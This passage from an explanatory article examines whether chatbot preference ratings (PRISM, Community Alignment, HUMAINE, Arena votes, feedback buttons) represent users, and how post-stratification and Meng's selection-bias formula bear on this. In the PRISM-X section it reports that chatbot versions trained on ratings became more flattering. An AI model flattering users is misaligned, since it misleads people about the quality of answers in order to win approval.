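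These features explained only 6% of the variation in scores, so the reason for GPT-4's low position remains mostly unknown. The word limit may also have contributed. The researchers told every model to answer in 50 words or fewer, but answers averaged 89 words. Longer answers scored better, so a model that kept to the limit could have lost points.

PRISM's participants preferred other models to GPT-4 for short discussions of sensitive subjects, but they might have ranked the models quite differently after a week of using them at work. The result therefore doesn't mean that GPT-4 was worse than Zephyr in general.

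### Meta's Community Alignment and other later datasets

Meta's Community Alignment dataset, first described in July 2025, has more raters than PRISM and covers more languages, but far fewer countries. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) hired 3,603 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India through a data-labeling platform. Pay ranged from $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education, far more than PRISM's £9. Raters chose the best of four answers, both to prepared prompts and to prompts they wrote themselves. They also explained their choice in 44% of the comparisons.

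| | Anthropic's early data | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Countries of residence | US | 38 | 5 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Median comparisons per rater | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Raters in samples balanced on age, gender and ethnicity | None | 473 | 2,215 |

Zhang and colleagues compiled most of these figures. For Anthropic, Chiang and colleagues instead count 143 people and twice as many conversations, presumably because each comparison contains two versions of one conversation.

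The Indian and Brazilian raters fill two of PRISM's largest gaps, and the new languages include Hindi and Portuguese. At least ten people judged the same four answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can measure disagreement directly. In PRISM, it is often hard to tell whether two people disagreed or had asked different questions, because participants wrote their own prompts.

The same paper reports a separate survey of 15,000 people recruited through YouGov, a polling company. The survey is easy to confuse with the dataset, and *Reflections and New Directions* mistakenly counts these people as participants in the dataset. The difference matters because YouGov matched the survey's samples to each country on age, gender, education and region, while the balanced part of the dataset matches only age, gender and ethnicity.

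The survey showed that models' answers vary less than people's preferences, a problem that better recruitment can't solve. Each respondent saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or writing help, and chose among four answers to each. Three of the answers came from a set that the researchers had edited to express different values, so one might be religious, another secular and the third in between. People's choices varied widely in all five countries. But when 21 leading models answered the same prompts freely in English, nearly all of them leaned toward secular values and individual self-expression. Only 41% of respondents had preferences within the range that the models covered.

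That figure is uncertain because it depends on the two scales of values the researchers used and on another AI model's classification of the answers, which was right 80% to 91% of the time on answers with known labels. Whatever the exact percentage, a religious rater can't express a preference for a religious answer if all the answers on offer are secular.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on PRISM's prompts. They replaced the human raters with an AI judge that always chose the answer closest to a given set of values, such as traditional ones. When the judge chose among PRISM's original answers, training barely changed the model's behavior. The researchers then asked a single model to write four answers that "represent diverse values" and let the judge choose among those. After training on these choices, the trained model expressed the judge's values more strongly than the original model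 in about 70% to 90% of comparisons. This suggests that PRISM's diverse participants were choosing from a fairly narrow range of answers, so their ratings may understate how much they disagree. Community Alignment instead uses varied answers like those the single model wrote.

*PLURAL* (2026), which introduces a newer dataset about values in several countries, also criticizes PRISM as too Western and too small for training a model for a particular country. PLURAL has about 18,000 examples each for India and Brazil. Community Alignment has more, about 54,000 for India and 33,000 for Brazil, even in PLURAL's count, which excludes Community Alignment's prepared prompts.

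### What recruitment fixes and what it doesn't

PRISM recorded which raters were American, which made it possible to check whether Americans ranked the models differently. Researchers can also set quotas, limit how much each person contributes, and advertise for missing groups. If too few older people take part, researchers can at least see and report the gap.

However, a panel can only fill quotas from its existing members. Prolific had almost no eligible members in Asia, so PRISM couldn't have recruited a large Asian sample through it, however carefully the study was planned. Kirk and colleagues say that panel members tend to be younger, better educated and more active online than the public. PRISM's task also required a laptop or desktop computer, which excluded people who go online only by phone.

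Panel members are volunteers too, and they choose which studies to take part in. Some drop out partway, as 104 people did between PRISM's survey and its conversations. Payment attracts some people who would never visit an arena for fun, but it also favors those who have spare time and need extra income. When asked what they used chatbots for, some PRISM participants mentioned other paid studies. Regular survey-takers like these may have learned what researchers usually want.

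Paid rating also differs from everyday use. About 61% of PRISM's conversations were about values or controversies because the researchers had asked for those topics, while people mostly use ChatGPT for practical guidance, writing and information. Paid raters also seldom act on the answers they rate. Someone who rates travel advice without taking the trip has less reason to notice that a recommended hotel has closed.

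The rules of a rating task can create incentives that affect the scores. In PRISM, participants continued the conversation with the model they first scored highest. Kirk and colleagues couldn't rule out that some participants gave a high score to an offensive or unreliable model because they thought it would be more interesting to talk to.

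## Whether different groups prefer different chatbots

A skewed group of raters gives a misleading result only if the people it leaves out would have judged differently. PRISM's rankings differed between regions, but some of its groups were too small to rule out chance as the reason. Two larger sources allow a better test: a paid study designed to compare demographic groups, and a public release of Arena votes that researchers can sort by language.

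### Age, politics and ethnicity

The paid study is HUMAINE, which Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) describe in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*. They recruited 23,404 people in the UK and the US through Prolific, paid them £9 an hour, and had them compare 28 models. Participants chose their own topics, and each message they typed went to two unnamed models. After at least three exchanges, they picked the better model overall or declared a tie, then did the same for four narrower qualities, such as communication style and trustworthiness. Arena's visitors can vote after a single answer, so HUMAINE's participants usually saw more answers before choosing.

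The researchers recruited people from 22 groups: three age bands and four ethnic groups in each country, plus three political affiliations in the US and five in the UK. A 30-year-old Hispanic Democrat belongs to three of these groups, so it isn't obvious which one explains that person's choice. The researchers used a version of the Bradley–Terry model that gives each chatbot an overall score, then adjusts it separately for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics.

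On average, a model's rank within a group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places when people were grouped by age, 1.5 by politics and 1.3 by ethnicity.

Rankings could differ widely by age. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, ranked first in the US and second in the UK among people aged 18 to 34, but fifth and tenth among those aged 55 or over. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with older raters, ranking first among them in both countries. In the US, a company would therefore have chosen a different model depending on whether it asked only younger or only older people.

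Ranks can make small differences look large, however. Many of the lower-ranked models had nearly equal scores, so a slight change in preferences could move one of them several places. Each group also made few comparisons, between 1,848 and 2,636 across 378 possible pairs of models, or about five to seven per pair. Some of the average shift must be due to chance. But the groups were of similar size, so chance alone probably doesn't explain why models moved about twice as far by age as by politics or ethnicity.

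Age differences in these rankings may also reflect what people asked about. Participants could discuss anything, and the most common subjects were health, sports, technology and cooking. If older people asked more about health and younger people more about technology, a model with weak medical answers would rank lower among older people even if everyone wanted the same kind of answer. The published rankings don't adjust for subject.

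Older raters also declared more ties, in 12.5% of overall comparisons compared with 9.7% for the youngest group. Petrova and colleagues interpret this as greater indecision, but some of these raters may have found the two models equally good. The difference was larger when people judged how well the models had performed the task, with ties in 39% of comparisons by older raters and 32% by the youngest group.

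Gemini 2.5 Pro was the clear overall winner in HUMAINE, despite the differences between groups. After adjusting the results to match census data, Petrova and colleagues estimated a 95.6% probability that it was the best of the 28 models. It also came first on all four narrower qualities. Someone choosing a single model for the general public could have picked it with some confidence, though newer models have since replaced those in the study.

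The researchers found that age matters most, but they compared it only with ethnicity and politics. They did not recruit by gender, education or income, and they acknowledge that such traits could reveal further differences. Their statistical model also assumes that the effects of age, ethnicity and politics simply add together. When they checked this using tie rates, some combinations of traits departed from the prediction by up to 8.5 percentage points. The largest departures were in the UK, where some combinations had very few observations. Only 26 came from Black supporters of Reform UK, for example.

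All three researchers work for Prolific, which sells access to the kind of participants the study used, so the company has a commercial interest in showing that recruited, demographically varied raters give different results from an anonymous crowd. This is a reason to want an independent check, which the team's published data make possible. All participants came from Prolific's panel, whose older members may be unusually comfortable with technology, so the difference between young and old could be larger in the wider population than in HUMAINE.

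*Creativity Benchmark* (2025) covers a narrower task, comparing how people rated chatbots' ideas for marketing. Its rankings, however, did not change significantly with age or gender. They differed modestly between countries. Respondents in Australia and the UK tended to prefer a DeepSeek model, while Americans favored OpenAI's o3, which ranked lower in the other two countries. The gap between the best and worst models was usually below 0.3 on the study's scale. If that scale uses natural logarithms, as Bradley–Terry scores often do, a gap of 0.3 means the best model would win only about 57% of comparisons with the worst. Differences in ranking between such similar models may matter little to the people using them.

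### Arena votes that cancel out

Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* that a single ranking of Arena's models hides strong disagreements between language groups. They analyzed a public release of votes on 52 models, with prompts in 116 languages. After removing "both are bad" votes, they had 89,193 votes with a winner and 19,375 ties.

They first counted how many decisive votes cancel out. Two votes cancel out if they are on the same pair of models and favor different ones. The share is nearly two-thirds according to the abstract, but 72.28% in the body of the paper.

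Fairly close contests would produce either figure, so neither shows that most of the votes are useless. Suppose 64 of 100 voters prefer model a and 36 prefer model b. The 36 votes for b cancel 36 of the votes for a, so 72% of the votes cancel out. The finding therefore means that the more popular model in a pair won about 64% of the decisive votes on average.

A 64–36 split could also arise if all voters agreed on what makes a good answer and one model gave the better answer to 64% of prompts. Some of the disagreement could even come from the same person favoring different models on different questions. Arena's data don't identify voters, so Moondra and colleagues could not separate these explanations.

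They also state in their abstract that win probabilities among the top 50 models are at most 53%. In the body of the paper, they link this figure to a 50-point gap on Arena's website between the top model and the one ranked 50th. The Bradley–Terry formula that Arena uses gives 57% for such a gap. The paper's figure is lower because its conversion table uses powers of *e* (about 2.718) instead of powers of 10. The error grows with the gap. For 400 points, the table gives 73%, although the researchers correctly explain elsewhere that such a gap means odds of about ten to one, or 91%.

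A 57% chance of winning is still modest, but the abstract is wrong to call two models with that gap "statistically indistinguishable". If they were equally likely to win each vote, a result of 570 votes to 430 would be very unlikely.

Moondra and colleagues also found that the overall ranking gave the actual winner at least a 70% chance in only about a tenth of votes. This is partly because Arena pairs similar models more often, since those comparisons help most to tell them apart. Even a perfect ranking would give two evenly matched models about the same chance of winning. The researchers acknowledge this, but point out that it doesn't explain why preferences differ between languages.

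### Rankings within a language

The team divided the votes by language, language family, type of task, and combinations of these. They fitted a separate Bradley–Terry ranking to each group with at least 50 votes, which produced 388 rankings besides the overall one.

The gap between the best and worst models was far larger in rankings within a language, by about a hundredfold according to the abstract. The order of the models also changed across language families, with five of the overall leaders moving by an average of 5 to 14 places. One of them, Grok 4 from Elon Musk's company xAI, came last of 52 in the family that includes Arabic, Hausa and Somali.

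Small groups of votes produce widely spread scores even when no real difference exists. Each vote compares two models, so 50 votes give each of the 52 models about two comparisons. A model that happens to win both has no recorded losses, so the formula gives it the highest score the software allows, and a model that loses both gets the lowest. The researchers compared the language groups with random groups of votes, whose scores were less spread out. This helps to rule out chance only if the random groups were as small as the language groups.

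Such a ranking may also order models that nobody has compared with each other. In the researchers' example, from Italian creative writing, a Llama model beat a version of GPT-4.1 in one vote, and o3 beat an Amazon model in another. The formula ranked all four, although nobody had compared either of the first two models with either of the last two.

Grok 4's last place should also be read with caution, because the model had at most 17 days to collect votes. The paper gives its release date as July 9, 2025, and the votes end on July 25. Probably very few of its votes were in Arabic or related languages.

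Another problem is that Moondra and colleagues tested each ranking on the same votes they had used to fit it. A ranking fitted to two votes can match both perfectly and still be wrong about a third. A fairer test would fit a ranking to half of the Polish votes and check whether it predicted the other half better than the overall ranking did.

The same problem affects their most striking result. They searched for a small set of rankings such that, for almost every vote, at least one would have predicted the winner with reasonable confidence. Five rankings covered more than 96% of votes, while the overall ranking alone covered 21%. They conclude that the vast majority of users fall into one of five "preference clusters".

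But each vote has only two possible winners, so a ranking with large gaps and its reverse would together "cover" every vote, even if voters had chosen at random. The selected rankings add to this doubt. When the required confidence was 65%, the five rankings came from votes on Thai prompts, creativity in Dutch, mathematics in Japanese, coding in Arabic and specialist knowledge in Romanian. Most of the votes they covered were in other languages. They were probably selected because small groups produce extreme scores, not because other voters share those groups' tastes.

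Comparing larger groups gives better evidence. The overall ranking fitted votes in Germanic languages, which include English, differently from votes in Slavic languages, and languages within each family showed similar patterns. Chance variation in a few small languages is less likely to explain this. The language groups probably differ, but the paper greatly overstates how precisely it can measure the differences.

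### When the majority reverses

Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for disagreement more directly in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, by checking whether most voters in one group prefer model a while most in another prefer model b. They used the same release of Arena votes, limited to 23 models and the four most common languages: English, Polish, Russian and Chinese. Polish was the second most common, although it had accounted for less than 1.6% of the votes on unchanged models in Arena's 2023–24 log.

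For each pair of models, they calculated a reversal rate, which is the probability that two randomly drawn votes come from languages whose majorities disagree about the pair. The five highest rates were between 42% and 47%. The table shows these pairs, with the number of votes in each language in parentheses.

| Models | Reversal rate | Majority for the first | Majority for the second |
|---|---|---|---|
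| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Opus 4 | 46.7% | Chinese (5), Polish (17), Russian (10) | English (54) |
| Llama 4 Maverick and Gemma 3 | 45.3% | Chinese (8), Polish (13), Russian (13) | English (64) |
| Mistral Medium and Llama 4 Maverick | 44.3% | English (127) | Chinese (19), Polish (30), Russian (14) |
| o4 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.9% | English (115) | Chinese (10), Polish (28), Russian (11) |
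| Qwen3 30B and Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 41.5% | Chinese (10), Polish (20) | English (64), Russian (8) |

A rate of 47% may sound as if nearly half of voters changed their preference, but it depends only on how many votes each side's languages have. If the languages on one side supply a share *a* of the votes on a pair, the reversal rate is

2 × a × (1 − a)

English speakers cast 54 of the 86 votes for the first pair, or 63%, so the formula gives 2 × 0.63 × 0.37, or about 47%. The result would be the same whether they preferred Claude by 28 votes to 26 or by 54 to none. The rate can never exceed 50%, even if two equally large groups disagreed completely.

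The majorities are also fragile, since three of five votes are enough to count Chinese voters as preferring a model. The 23 models form 253 pairs, and the table shows the five with the highest rates. If all voters chose at random, the English majority would differ from the majorities in all three other languages in about one pair in eight, or about 30 pairs. This is only a rough guide because the models weren't all equally good, but finding four such pairs is weak evidence that preferences really differ.

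Khalaf and colleagues provide stronger evidence by testing their results on votes they had set aside. They looked for a mix of models, which they call a lottery because each user would receive one drawn at random. An ordinary version of their method, which pools all votes, selected only Gemini 2.5 Pro. A "robust" version, designed to serve the worst-served language group as well as possible, divided users among four models.

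The researchers chose each mix using 80% of the votes and tested it on the rest. The robust mix did better for the worst-served group and slightly worse for the best-served ones. A pattern due entirely to chance would be unlikely to carry over to new votes. But some of the improvement may have come from mixing several models, which makes the result depend less on accidents in the data.

Khalaf and colleagues also applied their method to HUMAINE and found disagreement among ethnic groups and among political groups. This is some independent scrutiny of Prolific's data, but they did not analyze age, where Petrova's team had reported the largest differences.

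### Language and the quality of answers

Even a reliable difference in rankings between languages could reflect how well chatbots write each language rather than differences in speakers' tastes. A chatbot that writes elegant English may make grammatical mistakes in Polish or use phrases that sound badly translated. Polish voters would then rank it lower because its answers to them are worse, and English speakers might do the same if it wrote to them that badly.

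Moondra and colleagues describe language as the driving factor in the models' performance, which fits this explanation, but they also write about differing opinions and preferences. Their data can't distinguish the two, because an Arena vote shows which answer someone preferred in one language, not how the same person would have judged the models in another. People writing in different languages may also ask different questions. If people writing in Russian ask more about software and people writing in Polish ask more about recipes, differences between the two languages' rankings will partly reflect the subjects they ask about.

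Researchers could separate the effects of taste and language quality by asking bilingual people to rate the same models in both of their languages. If a rater preferred one model in English and another in Polish, the quality of the Polish would be a likely reason. If bilingual raters and other English speakers disagreed about the same English answers, a difference in taste would be more likely. HUMAINE and *Creativity Benchmark* come closer to isolating taste because the countries they compare are mainly English-speaking. They found fairly small differences between those countries.

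The cause matters to developers. If a model's Polish is poor, they need to improve its Polish, and changing its English answers to suit Polish voters would not help. The cause matters less to a Polish user choosing a chatbot, because a ranking based mainly on English prompts can put the wrong model first in either case.

### How little demographics reveal about one person

Group differences may suggest that a chatbot could use people's age or country to guess what they want. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) tested something close to this in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, using PRISM. For 1,309 participants with at least four conversations each, they used a program to try to predict which of two answers a person would rate higher in a conversation it hadn't seen.

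A program that treated everyone alike predicted people's preferences correctly 65.8% of the time. It used features of the answers, such as length and relevance to the prompt, and which model had written them. Adding participants' demographics and experience with chatbots lowered its accuracy by 0.55 percentage points. This can happen when a program learns accidental patterns that don't hold for other people, such as a preference shared by the few older Canadians in its training data.

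Other personal information helped very little. The most useful was participants' written comments on other conversations, which improved accuracy by 0.13 points. Replacing the shared program with a more flexible one, still without personal information, improved accuracy by 1.11 points.

Chen and colleagues did find stable differences between individual participants in how much they rewarded several features, above all length. Most people rated longer answers higher, but the strength of this preference varied widely. If it follows a bell curve with the average and spread that the researchers estimated, about 9% of participants preferred shorter answers when other features were equal. About six conversations per person was too little data to identify those people reliably. A person's preferences also changed from one conversation to the next, often by as much as preferences differed between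 people.

*PRISM-X* tested personalization with 530 participants from the original PRISM study, who returned two years later to compare four versions of a chatbot without knowing which was which. The researchers trained one version on everybody's PRISM ratings and another on the same ratings with a further adjustment for each individual. The third was an ordinary model. The fourth received a written description of the user. For some participants, this description contained only demographic details such as age, gender and employment, and for others it also summarized their past preferences.

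Participants saw one answer from each version and picked their favorite:

| Version | Share of first choices |
|---|---|
| Trained on everyone's ratings, adjusted to the individual | 31.8% |
| Trained on everyone's ratings | 28.5% |
| Ordinary model | 22.0% |
| Given a description of the user | 17.7% |

Most of the improvement came from training on everyone's ratings, even though the returning participants came from 52 countries. After longer conversations, they rated the version adjusted to each individual only 1.5 points higher, on a 100-point scale, than the version trained on the combined ratings. The participants evidently shared many preferences. Some of these may not be good for them, since both trained versions had become more flattering.

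The poor result for written descriptions is harder to interpret because that version gave shorter answers than the others. After the researchers adjusted for length, participants were no longer significantly less likely to choose it than the ordinary model. The result shows that one way of using personal details worked badly, but people of different ages or occupations may still want different things.

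Studies of other rating tasks have also found that demographics explain little. In *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues found that raters' demographics accounted for 8% of the variation in judgments of whether tweets were sexist. The content of the tweets mattered much more. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) tried to predict how individuals would rate texts. Knowing their gender, age, race and education didn't significantly improve the predictions, but knowing their earlier ratings helped considerably.

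Judging a tweet is different from choosing between two helpful answers, so the exact figures may not apply to chatbots, but the general pattern matches PRISM's results. Nationality was also a poor predictor of preferences, which varied widely within each of the five countries Zhang and colleagues surveyed.

### Why both findings can be true

*The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), a study of how people rate toxic comments, is named after the mistake of assuming that a group's average describes its members. Adding raters' demographic groups to a program that predicts their ratings didn't significantly improve its predictions in this study either, though the groups' average ratings could still differ.

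Suppose 55% of younger people prefer model A and 55% of older people prefer model B. If each group is large, a survey will easily detect the difference, and the two groups will rank the models in opposite orders. Yet guessing each person's choice from their age would be right only 55% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. If the two groups are the same size, age accounts for just 1% of the variation in people's choices, and the other 99% is disagreement among people in the same age group.

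How much group differences affect a ranking depends on how close the models are. If 75% of younger people and 65% of older people preferred model a, the difference would still be ten points, but both groups would rank model a first. This may be why HUMAINE had a clear overall winner while other models changed places between age groups.

The same arithmetic shows when a skewed sample gives the wrong answer. The error equals the difference between the groups' preferences multiplied by the difference between their shares of the sample and of the population. In the first example, suppose younger people make up 40% of the population but 80% of the raters:

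- Among the raters, 0.8 × 55% + 0.2 × 45% = 53% prefer model a.
- In the population, 0.4 × 55% + 0.6 × 45% = 49% prefer model a.

The raters choose the wrong model, but only because the vote was close. Their skewed ages add four points to model a's share. If the difference between the age groups stayed at ten points, any model that won more than 54% of the raters' votes would also win in the population. With a 30-point difference, however, the error would be 12 points, and a model could win 60% of the raters' votes and still lose in the population.

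## How far weighting can repair a skewed sample

If young people supply too many of the ratings, a developer who knows the raters' ages can count each young person's rating for less and each older person's for more. Statisticians call this post-stratification, because they sort people into groups, or strata, after collecting the answers. It corrects the mix of groups, but it fully repairs the sample only if the raters in each group have the same preferences as everyone else in that group.

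### Post-stratification step by step

The analyst divides the target population into groups and looks up the size of each one, often in a census. The next step is to find the average answer among the raters in each group. The analyst then combines these averages according to the groups' sizes in the population, not their shares of the ratings. If N is the number of people in a group and y is the average answer of its raters, then

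estimate = (N1 × y1 + N2 × y2 + …) / (N1 + N2 + …)

In this invented example, 10,000 people each vote once between models A and B:

| | Younger people | Older people |
|---|---|---|
| Share of raters | 70% | 30% |
| Share of population | 30% | 70% |
| Raters who prefer A | 60% | 40% |
| Weight of each vote | 0.43 | 2.33 |

Model A gets 54% of the raw votes (0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 40%). After weighting, it gets 46% (0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 40%), so model B wins instead.

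Each weight is the group's share of the population divided by its share of the raters. After weighting, an older rater has more than five times as much influence as a younger one, and the result depends heavily on just 3,000 people. Chance therefore affects the result more than it would if the sample were 10,000 people with the same mix of ages as the population.

Statisticians express this loss as an effective sample size, the number of randomly chosen people who would give an equally accurate result. *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) gives a formula for the loss from unequal weights. When raters are a small part of the population, it amounts to dividing the number of raters by 1 + CV², where CV is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their average. Here CV² is 0.76, so the 10,000 raters count as about 5,700. The margin of error grows from 1.0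 to 1.3 percentage points, a small increase compared with the eight-point error that weighting removes.

Weighting makes estimates less precise, especially when groups are small and the weights are extreme. A group with no raters can't be weighted, because there are no answers to multiply. Adults who don't use chatbots are such a group, so weighting users' ratings can extend a result to them only by assuming that they would agree with some of the users.

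### When raters differ from others in their group

The calculation above assumes that older people as a whole prefer model A at the same rate as older raters, 40%. Suppose instead that only 30% of all older people prefer it, and that those who do are about 1.6 times as likely to vote as those who don't. The true share of the population that prefers model A is then 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 30% = 39%.

The weighted result of 46% is closer to the actual 39% than the raw 54%, and it indicates the right winner. But it is still seven points too high, and its 1.3-point margin of error would lead a reader to think that 39% was practically impossible.

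Weighting can also make a result worse. Suppose 60% of all older people prefer model A, as does 60% of the whole population, but older people who prefer B are more likely to vote. The raw result of 54% is then six points too low, and weighting lowers it to 46%, which is 14 points too low. The recorded votes would be the same if weighting had helped, so an analyst can't tell from them whether it has.

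Weighting assumes that raters have the same preferences, on average, as non-raters with the same traits. Adding more traits can make this assumption more plausible. If older people who use chatbots every day like different answers from those who use them once a month, weighting by both age and frequency of use will work better than weighting by age alone. But chatbot preferences vary widely among people with the same age, sex and country, so raters could still differ considerably from non-raters within narrow groups.

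### How a million ratings can be worth forty

Xiao-Li Meng, a Harvard statistician, worked out exactly how far off a self-selected sample will be. The error depends on the correlation, across the whole target population, between whether a person rates and whether they prefer model A. If the two are uncorrelated, A's supporters are as common among raters as in the population, and the sample gives the right result. If supporters are more likely to rate, the correlation is positive and the sample overstates A's support.

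The size of the error also depends on how many people rate and how much they disagree. When few people rate, even a weak correlation can change the mix of raters considerably. It doesn't matter who rates if everyone has the same opinion.

To put this in symbols, let R be the first column, G the second, and f the share of people who rate. The share of raters who prefer A is the average of R × G divided by f. Subtracting the share of the whole population who prefer A gives

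error = (average of R × G − f × average of G) / f

The part in parentheses is the covariance of R and G, which equals their correlation, ρ, multiplied by the standard deviation of each. Because R is always 0 or 1, its standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing by f leaves

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

where σ is the standard deviation of opinion, which is 0.5 when people are evenly divided. The formula holds for any sample, however people came to be in it, as long as the ratings record what people really thought.

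In an invented example, half of 1,000 users prefer model A, and ratings come from 60 users who prefer it and 40 who don't. Support for A is therefore 60% among raters, ten points higher than among all users. A tenth of users rate, so f is 0.1 and the middle term is 3. The correlation between preferring A and giving a rating is about 0.067, and the standard deviation of preference is 0.5. Multiplying these three numbers gives the ten-point error.

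Suppose a chatbot has a billion users, evenly split between two kinds of answer, and a million of them rate once each. Suppose also that the correlation is only 0.005. Since f is 0.001, the middle term is about 31.6, and the error is 0.005 × 31.6 × 0.5 = 0.079, or 7.9 percentage points. A random sample of n people typically misses by about σ/√n, which is also 7.9 points when n is 40. The million ratings are therefore about as accurate as a random sample of 40 people. An analyst who treated the ratings as a random sample would report a margin of error of 0.1 points.

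When so few people rate, even a correlation of 0.005 corresponds to a substantial difference in behavior. Under Meng's formula, it means that about 1.16 in every thousand supporters rate, compared with 0.84 in every thousand opponents, so supporters are 38% more likely to rate. If they were twice as likely, the million ratings would be only as informative as answers from nine randomly chosen people. Differences of this size are quite plausible for rating buttons, which people often press because an answer pleased or annoyed them.

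Collecting more ratings in the same way wouldn't help. If a more prominent button made everyone ten times as likely to rate, supporters would still be 38% more likely to do so than opponents. The error would still be 7.9 points, but the reported margin of error would shrink. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026), which applies the formula to a poll for the 2024 US election, shows that if the correlation and the share who respond stay the same, a sample 100 times as large misses a close result by ten times as many standard errors.

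Random selection solves the problem by breaking the link between people's opinions and whether they take part. According to *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026), a review of methods for self-selected samples, random selection keeps the correlation between the two to roughly one divided by the square root of the population. For a billion users, that is about 0.00003, less than a hundredth of the correlation in the example.

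Weighting can reduce the correlation too, but Meng shows that unequal weights also enlarge the middle term of the formula. In the earlier example with two age groups, the weights enlarge it by about a third, so they would have to cut the correlation by more than about a quarter to reduce the error.

Nobody can calculate the correlation between people's opinions of a chatbot and whether they rate it from the ratings alone, because the data include only people who gave ratings. Pollsters can calculate the equivalent correlation after an election, when they learn how the whole population voted. From a large survey before the 2016 US election, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting a voting preference to the survey. With that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, would be about as accurate as answers from a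 random sample of 400. Chatbot developers have no equivalent of an election result, so they need another way to learn what non-raters think.

### The *Literary Digest* and the Xbox

In 1936, the *Literary Digest* mailed ten million poll cards, mostly to people listed in telephone books and car registrations, and nearly a quarter came back. The returned cards showed Franklin Roosevelt with 41% of the vote, but he won 60.8%. By Meng's measure, a random sample of six voters would typically have been as accurate.

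*President Landon and the 1936 Literary Digest Poll* argues that the poll failed because most of Roosevelt's supporters didn't return their cards, and that the mailing list was good enough to predict the winner. The usual explanation is that the list favored owners of cars and telephones, who were richer and more Republican than other voters. If the paper is right, even a perfect list might not have prevented the failure.

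The Literary Digest's 1936 poll cards also asked how people had voted in 1932, so the magazine could have weighted its results. In *Taking the Next Step in Exploring the Literary Digest 1936 Poll*, Chance, Kerr and Palmer do this weighting. Of the respondents who reported a 1932 vote, 50.7% had chosen the Republican, compared with just under 40% of actual voters. To correct for this, they count each former Republican voter as about 0.78 of a person and each former Democratic voter as 1.20, with similar adjustments for everyone else. The weighted results give Roosevelt 276 electoral votes, a narrow victory.

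Roosevelt won all but eight electoral votes in 1936. Weighting the Literary Digest poll by how respondents had voted in 1932 reduced its average error in the states only from about 19 points to 13 or 14, depending on the method. The weights removed the surplus of former Republican voters, but among people who had voted the same way in 1932, the likelihood of replying apparently still depended on whom they now supported.

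Large modern surveys can have the same problem. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares two 2021 surveys of Indian adults with data from the country's vaccination portal. Even after weighting, the larger survey, which typically had 25,000 respondents, overstated the share who had received a first dose by an average of 37 percentage points. The smaller survey, which had about 2,700 respondents, overstated it by 14.

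Adjustment worked far better for a poll on Microsoft's Xbox gaming platform before the 2012 US election. Wang, Rothschild and colleagues (2015), in *Forecasting elections with non-representative polls*, used the poll to test whether statistical adjustment could correct an extremely skewed sample. Nearly 346,000 people took part over 45 days. Men made up 93% of the sample but 47% of the electorate, while people aged 18 to 29 made up 65% of the sample but 19% of the electorate. The raw answers suggested a landslide for Mitt Romney, who lost to Barack Obama.

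When people first took part, they gave their sex, race, age, education, state, party, political views and 2008 vote. Wang and colleagues sorted them into all 176,256 possible combinations of these traits. Each combination had an average of two participants, too few for a simple average within it to be useful. They therefore used multilevel regression, which estimates the effect of each trait from everyone who shares it and relies on similar groups where data are scarce. They then weighted the estimates to match exit polls from 2008.

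On the day before the election, the adjusted estimate of Obama's share was within 0.6 percentage points of the result. Even for women aged 65 and over, who are rare on a gaming platform, the method estimated Obama's support at 49.5%, close to the 48.5% in the 2012 exit poll.

Party and past vote probably explain much of this success. Most people who voted for Obama in 2008 did so again, so people with the same party and past vote mostly agreed, and it mattered little which of them chose to respond. No similarly strong predictor of chatbot preferences is known, and developers have nothing like an exit poll to supply population totals for one. The researchers used only population data from 2008, as a forecaster in 2012 would have had to, but they published their analysis after the election, when they knew the result, and its success doesn't guarantee that the method would work again.

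### What can be weighted in each channel

Developers and researchers have very different information about their raters:

| | Available for weighting | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Rating buttons | Language, device, rough location, topic, frequency of use | Education, income, the reason a user didn't rate |
| Comparison arenas (public logs) | Language, time, type of prompt | Age, sex, country, education |
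| Recruited raters | Whatever the researchers ask | People outside the panel, the reason members joined |

#### Rating buttons

A chatbot company has an advantage over most pollsters because it has records of the users who don't respond. It can check whether raters differ from other users in the languages they write in or the topics they write about, and weight the raters to match all its users.

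In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, two researchers at Cisco test weighting in a simulation. They took AI-written answers that GPT-4 had already scored, about 62% of which counted as good, and simulated users who rated some answers and ignored others. When the ratings were skewed only because some topics attracted more of them, weighting by topic brought the estimated share of good answers to within 0.2 percentage points of the true figure.

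The method did much worse when dissatisfied users were up to ten times as likely to rate as satisfied ones. The raw ratings then implied that 26% of answers were good, and weighting by topic raised this only to 38%. Topic weights can't correct for dissatisfied users being overrepresented within each topic. The researchers also left out almost half of the conversations because the program that sorted them couldn't find a clear topic.

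The estimate came closer, at 55%, with the added assumption that a dissatisfied user is typically about 2.5 times as likely to rate as a satisfied one. Its 95% interval ran from 38% to 72%, too wide to detect most changes between two versions of a chatbot.

The researchers say that any company can get the figures it needs from its own feedback. But a surplus of thumbs-down could also come from bad answers. About four in five ratings on Claude are positive, so assuming that dissatisfied users rate more often could even push the estimate in the wrong direction.

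Some companies look at behavior such as copying an answer, but this has a similar bias. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that people often copy good answers to factual questions but seldom copy anything from an open-ended chat, however much they like it. Weighting by type of task would correct for that, but not for satisfied users who read a factual answer and don't copy it.

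#### Comparison arenas

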